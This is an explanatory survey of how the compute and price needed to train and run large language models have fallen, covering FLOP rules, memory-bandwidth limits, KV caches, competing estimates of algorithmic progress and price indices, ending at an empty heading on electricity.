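# Algorithmic progress in inference efficiency, and how it relates to training efficiency and parameter count

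## What it takes to train and to run a language model

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. A developer pays once to train it, and then somebody pays each time it answers. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, matched benchmark scores with archived price lists and found that the price of running a model that reaches a given score fell roughly five- to tenfold a year. This isn't a direct measure of how fast AI research is advancing, because a lower price can also come from cheaper chips, competition between sellers, or engineering that makes an existing model run faster without helping anyone build a better one. After removing the effects of competition and hardware, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the price about threefold a year. Some well-known estimates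 of how fast *training* gets cheaper are also near threefold, but Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, warns against finding the match reassuring, because the figures measure different things.

The difference between training compute and running compute matters to forecasters. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models a world in which AI systems do part of the work of AI research, and asks whether progress could then accelerate without more chips or people. The largest source of uncertainty in the answer is how quickly the running compute needed to do the same work falls. Existing estimates of this rate differ by an order of magnitude.

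### Counting the operations

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, a model combines the tokens so far with a long list of learned numbers, called parameters or weights. Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one addition or multiplication. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, software runs the model over a huge body of text and adjusts the parameters to reduce the pretraining loss. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text, so a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2 (in natural logarithms) means that the correct token typically got a probability of about 14 per cent.

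Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the arithmetic that most people in the field now use. Take a dense model, meaning one in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Each parameter enters one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP to process a token. Training needs that forward pass and then a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much arithmetic again. That makes 2N + 4N = 6N per training token. For D tokens of training text:

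- training compute ≈ 6 × N × D
- inference compute per token ≈ 2 × N

For example, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*). Training therefore took about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Running the model takes 2 × 70 billion, or 140 billion FLOP, per token.

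Dividing the rule for training by the rule for running gives 3D, so training a dense model takes as much arithmetic as running it on three times as many tokens as it trained on. For Chinchilla that is 4.2 trillion tokens, which a service handling 100 billion tokens a day would reach in six weeks. This is consistent with what *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, Epoch AI, 2023) reports, that a model's lifetime running compute is often far larger than its training compute, even though a single use takes a tiny amount by comparison.

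Both rules leave out attention, the step in which models of this type, called transformers, relate the current token to all the earlier ones. The computation it takes grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because they trained on passages of 1,024 tokens, but users now feed in whole books. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) gives an operation count for attention. By that count, attention in Llama 3 70B, a Meta model the same size as Chinchilla, takes about 335 billion FLOP per new token when 128,000 tokens precede it. That is more than double the 140 billion the 2N rule gives, so the rule is suitable only for short texts.

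### Memory traffic and the cache of past tokens

An operation count is also a poor guide to how long a computation takes. A chip has to fetch each weight from memory before it can multiply by it, and when a model is generating text, the fetching usually takes longer than the multiplication.

Processing the prompt is easier than writing the answer. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chips can process them together and fetch each weight only once. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, describe this phase, called prefill, as often limited by arithmetic, much like training. In the next phase, called decoding, the model writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. The chips have to fetch all the weights again for every new token.

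Singh's figures show that decoding for a single user takes far more time for reading weights from memory than for arithmetic. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3 70B occupies 140 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform 989.5 trillion operations a second but read only 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it must perform about 295 operations per byte read to use its full arithmetic capacity. Decoding for a single user requires only one operation per byte. The model is too big for one H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. If the model were split evenly across two, each token would take about 21 milliseconds for reading and 0.07 milliseconds for arithmetic.

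The standard remedy is batching: the software advances many users' answers at once, so that one reading of the weights serves them all. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, writes the time for one step as the larger of two quantities:

- reading time = (bytes per weight × N) ÷ memory bandwidth
- arithmetic time = (2N × users in the batch) ÷ operations per second

Only the arithmetic grows with the number of users. Until the two times are equal, at about 295 users on an H100, adding a user costs nothing and each token gets cheaper. Beyond that point everyone waits longer and nobody saves. (A provider that wants answers to appear as fast as possible runs into another limit, which Erdil finds in the time chips spend exchanging partial results.)

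The remedy works less well for long texts because the model must store data for every token. In every layer, attention computes two vectors for each token: a key, which is used to determine how strongly that token affects later ones, and a value, which holds the information it passes on to them. Neither changes afterwards. As *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) explains, transformers store these vectors in a KV cache to avoid recomputing attention. For Llama 3 70B, the cache takes 327,680 bytes per token, or about 42 gigabytes for a conversation of 128,000 tokens.

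Users can share the weights, but each has a separate cache, and the chips must read that whole cache for every new token. With four such conversations in a batch, the caches produce more memory traffic than the weights do. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for the weights and at most eleven of these caches, far fewer than 295.

Chips' arithmetic speed has grown faster than their memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Estimates of how much text the world's chips can serve may therefore be too high or too low if they count only arithmetic speed. In November 2026, Jason Li of Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute had grown 2.6-fold.

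### What goes into the price of a task

The price of getting a model to do something is a product of four terms:

price of a task = tokens per task × FLOP per token × cost per delivered FLOP × seller's markup

The cost per delivered FLOP depends on a chip's rental price and its utilisation, the fraction of its peak speed that it achieves. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, as Erdil assumes, a million tokens from a 70-billion-parameter model would cost about 8 cents at full utilisation and 52 cents at 15 per cent, the utilisation Erdil uses as an example. One provider was charging about 90 cents in 2024, 1.7 times the estimated cost at 15 per cent utilisation. That fits Erdil's conclusion that companies serving openly available models charged less than twice their chip rental.

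Algorithms can change only some of these terms. They can raise or lower the number of tokens. "Reasoning" models, for example, write out long chains of intermediate steps, so a task can cost more even while each token gets cheaper. Algorithms can also cut the operations per token, by getting the same quality out of a smaller model or by using a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token.

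Better serving software raises utilisation, which saves money, but the model performs as many operations as before. Byrnes points out that such gains do not show up in a count of FLOP and that they are limited, because no chip can exceed its peak speed. A provider at 15 per cent utilisation could improve at most about sevenfold. Chip rents and markups depend on manufacturing and competition, so a fall in either is not evidence of algorithmic progress.

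### What would count as general progress

The term "algorithmic efficiency" is ambiguous. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) defines it by the compute needed to train or run a model of a given performance, but then deals only with training. Training compute, inference compute and parameter count don't necessarily change together. To compare them, one has to hold capability fixed, say at a certain pretraining loss or benchmark score, and ask how much training compute a developer needs to reach it, how much inference compute a user needs to do a given task at that quality, and how many parameters the model must have.

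A better way to train a language model can also reduce its parameter count and the compute needed to run it. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, but made the model a quarter of the size and used over four times as much text. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests, and it needed 140 billion FLOP per token to run, compared with 560 billion for Gopher.

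Batching, by contrast, produces an inference-only gain. It can cut the cost per token by a factor of a hundred or more when texts are short, but it doesn't change the model's parameter count or the compute needed to train it.

General progress, then, means needing less compute to train a model of given capability, or getting more capability from given training compute. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, writing in February 2026, defines progress in AI software in the same way, and counts better training data as part of it, which makes "algorithmic" a bit of a misnomer. The definition leads to a convenient unit called effective compute: physical training compute multiplied by the gain in training efficiency since some reference date. If a developer uses three times as many FLOP as before, and better methods have halved the compute needed for a given result, effective compute has grown sixfold. Hernandez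 and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, had already observed that gains from hardware and from algorithms multiply in this way. A single multiplier does assume that a new method helps small and large training runs equally, and Ho doubts that. (Tadepalli uses "effective compute" differently, for the research labour that a stock of chips supplies when running AI systems.)

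Catch-up progress is the rate at which the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls after some model has first reached it. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best capability attainable with a given amount of compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that only catch-up progress is easy to measure, because it requires just release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing what older methods would have achieved with far more compute than anyone gave them, which researchers can only extrapolate from smaller experiments.

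The two rates could differ a lot. Followers know that the goal is reachable, may know roughly how the leader reached it, and can train on text that the leader's model produced. These advantages help them catch up faster but don't make the next advance any easier. But if extra compute brings diminishing returns at the frontier, better algorithms may matter most there.

The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score shows how much it costs to match what a model can already do. Gundlach and colleagues found that while this price fell, the cost of running the best available model rose.

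## How fast the compute needed for training has fallen

Most estimates of training efficiency are based on models that companies and universities happened to train, and the data on those models is patchy. Companies often keep training compute secret, and capability is difficult to measure because a benchmark that was hard two years ago is usually too easy to distinguish between today's models.

### Two ways of reading the record

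The simpler method is to fix a score, find the model that had reached it with the least training compute by each date, and draw a line through these models. The slope gives the yearly saving. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition. The method requires no theory of how compute affects ability, but the line often passes through only two or three models, and one inefficient training run can change its slope. Anson Ho's February 2026 survey for Epoch AI gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and took roughly a fifth of the training compute. Grok 4 probably used far more compute than the best methods of the day required, since a fivefold saving every month would compound to an implausible 244-million-fold saving in a year.

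Errors in the compute figures don't cancel out either, because the method keeps only the model trained with the least compute at each score. One figure that is much too low can determine the whole line, while a figure that is too high is usually excluded.

The other method writes down a formula that links performance, compute and time, and fits it to all the models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did this in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), which is still the usual baseline. They gathered more than 200 results from language models of 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text, and fitted a scaling law (a formula for how loss falls as models and datasets grow) with an added time term. In simplified form:

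loss = E + A × e^(−pt) ÷ N^α + B × e^(−qt) ÷ D^β

Here N is the parameter count, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years. E is the irreducible loss, which no model could remove because text is not fully predictable. The other constants come from the fit. If p and q were zero, this would be an ordinary scaling law with no algorithmic progress. When they are positive, the number of parameters needed to reach a given loss falls at the rate p/α per year, and the number of tokens at the rate q/β. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so it falls at the sum of the two rates.

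The fitted sum means that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a saving of about 2.8-fold a year, and the interval runs from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. (The total is steadier than its division between parameters and data.)

It is hard to tell from the data whether larger training budgets or better methods lowered the loss, because budgets grew and methods improved year after year. The formula also assumes that every laboratory is equally advanced at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result badly in either direction, and Ho concedes that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. With updated data, Epoch AI keeps the central estimate of threefold a year but widens the 95 per cent interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

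### Later estimates run higher

The 2024 paper measures only pretraining loss. Later work uses benchmark scores, which also reflect post-training, when developers refine a pretrained model with examples and reinforcement learning (rewarding it for good answers).

To get round the short life of benchmarks, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Each model gets a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty. The expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability passes difficulty. Two models that never sat the same test are then comparable, so long as other models link their tests. The next step relates capability to training compute:

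capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with ln(training compute) when the recipe stays the same, and b measures the quality of the recipe. To find k, the researchers used three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four models that differ in size but share a recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, excluding those trained by distillation, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore match the previous year's capability with ln(training compute) lower by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or 1.77, which means using about a sixth of the compute.

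That figure is only as reliable as k, which is estimated from twelve models. The first two Llama families imply savings of fivefold and fourfold a year. Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold, and Ho and colleagues could neither explain the difference nor find a strong reason to discard the higher estimate. Their full range is 1 to 50. Following the models with the best recipes (the highest b) instead of those with the highest capability also raises the central estimate to ninefold.

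The highest well-known figure comes from Aaron Scher's work on catch-up progress, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher used the line-drawing method on models from 2023 to 2025, with a separate line for every five points on an index of ten benchmarks. A weighted average of the slopes gave a 57-fold reduction a year, hence the "60×" in the paper's title. The median slope gave a 16-fold reduction. As a check, Scher compared two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The later one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, beat Qwen2.5-72B using about a tenth of the training compute.

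The slopes range from about twofold a year at one score to 30,000-fold at another, which critics took as a sign that the method is unreliable. They suspected that two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, were responsible. Scher reran the analysis without them, which lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. Other objections are harder to test. Newer models may have been trained more on the kinds of question in the index. Many are also reasoning models, which do better partly because they use more compute on each answer, so some of the apparent saving is compute that has moved from training to inference. For the following year, Scher expected twentyfold, which is lower than the headline figure, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. Even a leading critic agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up progress.

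Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI survey was that, counting post-training, the compute needed fell tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. This is higher than the pretraining figure partly because early reasoning models alone may have brought gains equivalent to about ten times the training compute on some tests. But public figures for post-training compute are too scarce to establish a trend. Ho also makes a simpler comparison between GPT-3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much training compute but does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The difference implies a saving of two- to fivefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a 2025 guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

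The estimates share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, the compute needed for training has probably fallen several-fold a year. Whether the estimate is threefold, sixfold or tenfold depends mostly on the assumptions used.

### Gains that grow with scale

A tenfold yearly gain is hard to reconcile with what has changed inside the models. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate V3's methods would have to be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. V3 uses a mixture of experts and different forms of attention, but it is still a transformer, like GPT-2.

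Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used experiments to look for the missing gains. They first ran ablations on a small transformer, replacing one component at a time with an older version and measuring how much compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), the encoding of word order, and the normalisation that keeps numbers inside the network in a workable range. Most of the newer versions reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

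The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings predicts that a modern transformer should need 21.7 times less compute than the baseline, an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. LSTMs, which read text in order and carry forward a running summary, were the dominant design before transformers arrived in 2017. Multiplying 7.9 by estimates from the literature for mixture of experts (twofold), better datasets (threefold) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6-fold) gives a total of 76-fold. The 2024 paper's estimate for the same period is 22,000-fold.

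The researchers then varied the size of the models. They trained transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 million to 20.5 million, and fitted a curve to each design:

loss − E = a × C^(−s)

When loss falls equally steeply with training compute for two designs, the better one saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but if the newer design's loss falls more steeply, that proportion grows with scale. Setting the two loss curves equal shows that the saving is proportional to C raised to the power 1 − (old s ÷ new s), where C is training compute and s is the steepness of a design's curve.

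Modern transformers and transformers with older components had nearly the same s, but the LSTM had a smaller one. A transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a loss 3.4 above the irreducible level, and 29 times less to reach a loss 2.5 above it.

A second gain that depends on scale comes from the switch to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data. The earlier recipe of Kaplan and colleagues put too much of any extra compute into parameters and too little into data. That error is harmless in small runs but wastes more compute as training budgets grow. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the waste from the formulas, assuming that developers had followed Kaplan's recipe and then switched to Chinchilla's.

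Extending both results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training budget in 2023, gives this breakdown:

- LSTM to transformer: 352-fold
- rebalancing parameters and data: 3.7-fold
- everything else: 2.6-fold

Together these give a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The first two make up 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. On this account, much of the seemingly steady progress came from a couple of inventions that became more valuable as compute budgets rose. A developer training with 10¹⁶ FLOP would have seen only about a 20-fold gain over the period, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of better chips under Moore's law.

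The 352 figure is the weak point because nobody has measured it. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figure is right only if the curves hold for another five orders of magnitude. A slightly different slope would change it a great deal. Few researchers have tuned LSTMs for large compute budgets, so better tuning might close some of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the slopes by 25 per cent in each direction and found that the two big changes still accounted for most of the gain, though the size of the gain changed. They tested none of the newer techniques in DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2, another Chinese model, such as splitting the network into hundreds of small experts.

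The 2024 paper's interval, compounded over ten years, runs from about 380-fold to 17 million-fold, so it also means little that 3,360 is within a factor of seven of 22,000.

Because the slopes differ, the measured rate of efficiency progress depends on the architecture used as the baseline. If developers kept training the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer with 4.1 times more compute each year and invented nothing, their efficiency relative to an LSTM would grow 63 per cent a year, because the gap widens with scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gain over an ordinary dense transformer would stay at twofold.

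The effect of scale inflates the rates that companies quote less if they update their baseline often. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that companies compare each new model with the scaling curve of the previous year's methods, and gives a hypothetical example. A 2026 model takes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and the previous year's methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, a 3.3-fold gain. To remove the effect of scale, the company would train a model with the new methods on the previous year's budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5-fold. The bias is modest because compute only tripled between the two measurements, but it is much larger in a comparison that goes back to 2012.

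### GPT-2 for $73

Reproducing an old model is a more concrete test, and in this example both the old and new models are transformers. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported that nanochat, a small open-source training program, could match GPT-2 on a standard set of tests for about $73. OpenAI's original run in 2019 would have cost about $43,000 at the cloud prices of the day. The cost therefore fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

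A rough decomposition shows how little of this is algorithmic. GPT-2 took 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, at $8 per chip-hour. Nanochat took eight H100s for about three hours, at $3. A TPU v3 can perform about 123 trillion operations a second, an eighth as many as an H100. The saving therefore divides into three factors:

- cheaper rental per chip-hour: 2.7-fold
- faster chips: 8-fold
- less chip capacity used, after allowing for speed: about 27-fold

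Only the last, which is 1.6-fold a year, could come from algorithms and data. Even that may be too high, because it includes any improvement in utilisation. If nanochat keeps its chips twice as busy as OpenAI did in 2019, the saving in operations is about 14-fold, or just under 1.5-fold a year. Nanochat does use software that speeds up attention without changing what the model computes. It also has a newer optimiser, several changes to the network, and training text filtered for educational value.

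This is well below threefold a year, which would have compounded to 2,200-fold. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so it could not benefit from the switch to transformers, the largest gain in the breakdown by Gundlach and colleagues. Its training budget was also small by later standards. The result is consistent with their account of slow progress at small scale, though one small model isn't enough to establish how fast progress is at the frontier.

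### How much comes from better data

Better training text could also explain the fast rates, but the experiments mostly did not test it. Comparing datasets by loss is difficult because the loss depends on the text used to measure it. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. They took their threefold allowance for better data from an earlier comparison of training sets, in which most of the older web collections were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. The same study reported a tenfold gain from its own newly filtered collection.

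Ho thinks most of the gain may come from better data, based partly on an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge. Early models trained on nearly raw web pages. Developers now filter their text heavily, adjust the mix of subjects, and add synthetic text written by other models to teach particular skills. They also pay a lot for data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion. According to Epoch AI, capabilities rose in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that rise, which is hard to explain by gains that depend on scale.

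Some of the apparent saving in training compute may come from how compute is counted. When a small model learns from text written by a large one, published figures normally count only the small model's training, which makes it look more efficient than it is. This can't be the whole explanation, because studies that try to exclude such models still find fast progress.

The effects of better data and larger scale may also be hard to separate, because a better dataset could make loss fall more steeply with compute. Its benefit would then grow in larger runs, as the transformer's did. Nobody has published an experiment that tests this at frontier scale.

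### The break in pretraining loss in 2026

All these estimates rely on data from before 2026 and on outsiders' guesses about the leading companies' models. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal measurements of pretraining loss, which he called log-perplexity, and proposed it as a common measure of progress (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

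*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) used 13 models, all tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's code. The research organisation METR fitted a line with one bend to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Scaling laws normally lead one to expect the opposite, since each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of compute. The curve loss − E = a × C^(−s), with C now standing for effective compute, gives the growth implied by a given fall:

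yearly growth in ln C = yearly fall in loss ÷ (s × (loss − E))

OpenAI has published neither s nor E for this test, so one can only try plausible values. Chinchilla's experiments gave an s of about 0.154, and Gundlach and colleagues found 0.093. With a loss of 0.8 for the months since February, effective compute has been growing 3.5-fold to 8-fold a year if E is zero, and 29-fold to 270-fold a year if E is 0.5. The data therefore point to a large acceleration but are not enough to determine its rate.

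The same calculation for the earlier period, at a loss of 0.9, gives growth of only 1.2-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Training efficiency alone was probably improving faster than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2 had barely lower loss than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Efficiency could still have improved rapidly over that time, because OpenAI may have used better methods to make its models cheaper instead of better at prediction, and it put much of its effort into post-training.

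For the same reason, the steep part of the curve may include several years of stored progress, as the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On that reading, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research, then caught up on compute in a few quick steps. The two fitted slopes average roughly 0.05 a year over the whole four years, so a good part of the bend could come from timing.

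The chart does not show physical training compute. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed the release but wanted a version with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without that information, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the wider acceleration in AI research. Pachocki expects further gains and suggests that AI could bring a burst of advances in pretraining methods as early as 2027.

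The measurement has problems too. OpenAI says its sample of unseen text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but points out that GPT-4o introduced a new way of splitting text into tokens, which the figures may not correct for. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so the change would hide some progress in 2024 and exaggerate the contrast with 2026. The results also depend on the choice of test, because a company that adds more code to its training mix will lower its loss on code more than its loss on other text.

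Capability scores do not show the same bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news item, reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Loss can't measure that difference. It also doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when publishing Anthropic's own falling loss curve on 4 December.

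Measuring progress by pretraining loss alone leaves out a large part of the improvement in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that, among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed pretraining loss rose about half as fast as the best open models improved overall, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, this measure misses roughly half of their improvement.

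## How fast the cost of running models has fallen

AI companies rarely publish how much computation their models use per answer, but they publish prices. If sellers compete hard enough, prices can't stay far above the cost of running the models. Researchers therefore treat falling prices as an indirect sign that inference is becoming more efficient, and then try to remove the effects of other causes.

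### From archived prices to a threefold rate

The most thorough attempt to measure this decline is *The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and colleagues, revised in March 2026. They took prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from the Internet Archive's copies of Artificial Analysis, a website that compares models and providers. For each model and date, they recorded the lowest available price for input tokens (the prompt) and for output tokens (the answer and any reasoning). They then multiplied these prices by the number of tokens Epoch AI had counted when it ran the models on standard tests, which gave the cost of running a whole test on a given date.

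The price data cover three tests: GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions; a mock version of AIME, a mathematics competition; and SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real software bugs. GPQA Diamond has the most data, with 138 prices for 93 models, while SWE-bench Verified has only 21 prices for 19 models.

The researchers then dropped the bad deals. A model stayed in the main sample only if no earlier model had scored higher at a lower cost. To these models, which lie on what economists call the price-performance frontier, they fitted a regression:

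log(cost of the test) = a + b × log(score ÷ (1 − score)) + c × time

The coefficient b measures how much more a better score costs, and c measures how the cost of a given score changes each year. Using the odds of a right answer instead of the raw score accounts for each further point costing more as a model nears 100 per cent.

To remove the effect of shrinking profit margins, they repeated the regression with open-weight models only. Anyone can download and host such a model, so no seller can charge much more than the model costs to run. Lastly, they divided the result by 1.43, assuming that the same computing power gets 30 per cent cheaper every year (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43). The table gives the yearly fall in cost for a fixed score, with 90 per cent intervals.

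| Test | All models on the frontier | Open-weight models only | Open-weight, after hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5), 53 prices | 4.6-fold (2.2 to 9.6), 35 prices | 3.2-fold (1.5 to 6.8) |
| Mock AIME | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9), 42 prices | 4.7-fold (1.9 to 11.3), 30 prices | 3.3-fold (1.4 to 7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32.2), 13 prices | too few models | none |

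The threefold rate comes from the last column. Tadepalli gives the GPQA figure as 3.22-fold a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.54 to 6.75. The cost halves in about 19 months at the bottom of that range and in a little over four months at the top. Because the figure depends on a small set of open models over a short period, Tadepalli pools it with three estimates of training efficiency. The SWE-bench interval is so wide that costs on that benchmark may not have fallen.

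Dividing the first column by the second gives the share of the fall that Gundlach and colleagues' method attributes to competition. For GPQA Diamond, the 5.3-fold fall splits into factors of 1.15 for competition, 1.43 for hardware and 3.2 for algorithms. For the mathematics test, the factor for competition is 2.5. That may be an overestimate, because companies such as OpenAI could have found ways to save computation that open-weight developers didn't know about. The method would count those savings as competition.

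The rate of decline also varies widely with model performance. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by GPQA score, the cost of reaching the highest band fell 31-fold a year, but the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold, or 1.2-fold after allowing for hardware. The researchers suspect that developers of the stronger models made more use of distillation or mixtures of experts. In the band between 40 and 60 per cent, closed models suddenly became much cheaper but open ones did not, which looks more like a price war than a technical advance.

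### Price per token, per task and per correct answer

Earlier work found much faster falls. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI applied the line-drawing method used for training compute to the price per token. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year. Across six benchmarks and several such scores, the rates ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold.

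The rate of 900-fold per year comes from four models. GPT-4o cost $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024, and in December a small Microsoft model, Phi 4, matched its GPQA score for 12 cents per million. The price of that score fell about 60-fold in seven months, but that pace is unlikely to continue for another year.

Price per token can mislead because models differ in how much they write. Suppose an older model charges $10 per million tokens and solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, for one cent. A newer reasoning model charges $1 per million but uses 8,000 tokens, so the same problem costs 0.8 cents. The price per token has fallen by 90%, but the cost of solving the problem has fallen by only 20%. Cottier and colleagues left reasoning models out of their analysis for this reason. They also checked six of their trends against token counts and found that costs had fallen nearly as fast as prices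 per token. In the trend where the two differed most, the cost fell 200-fold a year and the price per token 400-fold.

Token counts therefore explain only part of the gap between Epoch AI's median of 50-fold and Gundlach and colleagues' five- to tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues offer two other explanations: they had almost ten times as many models for each fit, and their data start in April 2024, after what may have been an unusually fast early period. The second explanation is doubtful, because Epoch AI's median rate rose to 200-fold when its researchers excluded data from before 2024. The early period was therefore slower, at least in their data. The explanation could hold only if the fall slowed sharply after Epoch AI's data ended in early 2025.

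A likelier reason is that each line starts with the first model to reach a milestone. No rival can sell the same ability at that point, so the launch price may include a premium that disappears once rivals catch up. Cottier and colleagues thought that shrinking margins might explain some of the price falls but found no clear evidence of it.

Even the price of a task leaves out the cost of failure. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the cost of one attempt by the probability that it succeeds:

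cost-of-pass = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

A model that costs 2 cents per attempt and is right one time in four has a cost-of-pass of 8 cents. If no model can solve a problem, or if a human expert would be cheaper, the researchers use the expert's estimated fee. They tracked the cost of the cheapest option, averaged over all problems, as new models came out between May 2024 and February 2025. This cost halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and every 7.1 months on AIME, equivalent to a 24-fold and a 3.2-fold fall per year, respectively.

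The two rates describe less than they seem to, because Erol and colleagues fitted a curve with a floor:

cost = a × e^(−bt) + c

The halving times apply only to the part above c, so the whole cost falls more slowly. On simpler arithmetic and on knowledge questions, the whole cost dropped early and then levelled off. Because the measure includes the expert's fee, it also falls when models become able to solve new problems. An AIME problem costs $15.33 on average, nearly all of it for the expert, when only the small Llama 3.1 8B is available, and $2.03 when only OpenAI's o3-mini is. Most of that saving comes from problems that Llama can't solve at all, rather than from a lower cost of solving the ones it can.

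The measure shows when a model with expensive tokens is worth using. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 costs about 400 times as much as Llama 3.1 8B per correct two-digit addition, but less than a fifth as much on AIME, with the expert as a fallback. A price index based on tokens would rate o1 as worse in both cases. Erol and colleagues also tried running the same model three or four times and taking the majority answer, but this didn't make correct answers cheaper on any of their six benchmarks. They conclude that most of the savings came from better models.

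### Measuring electricity instead of prices

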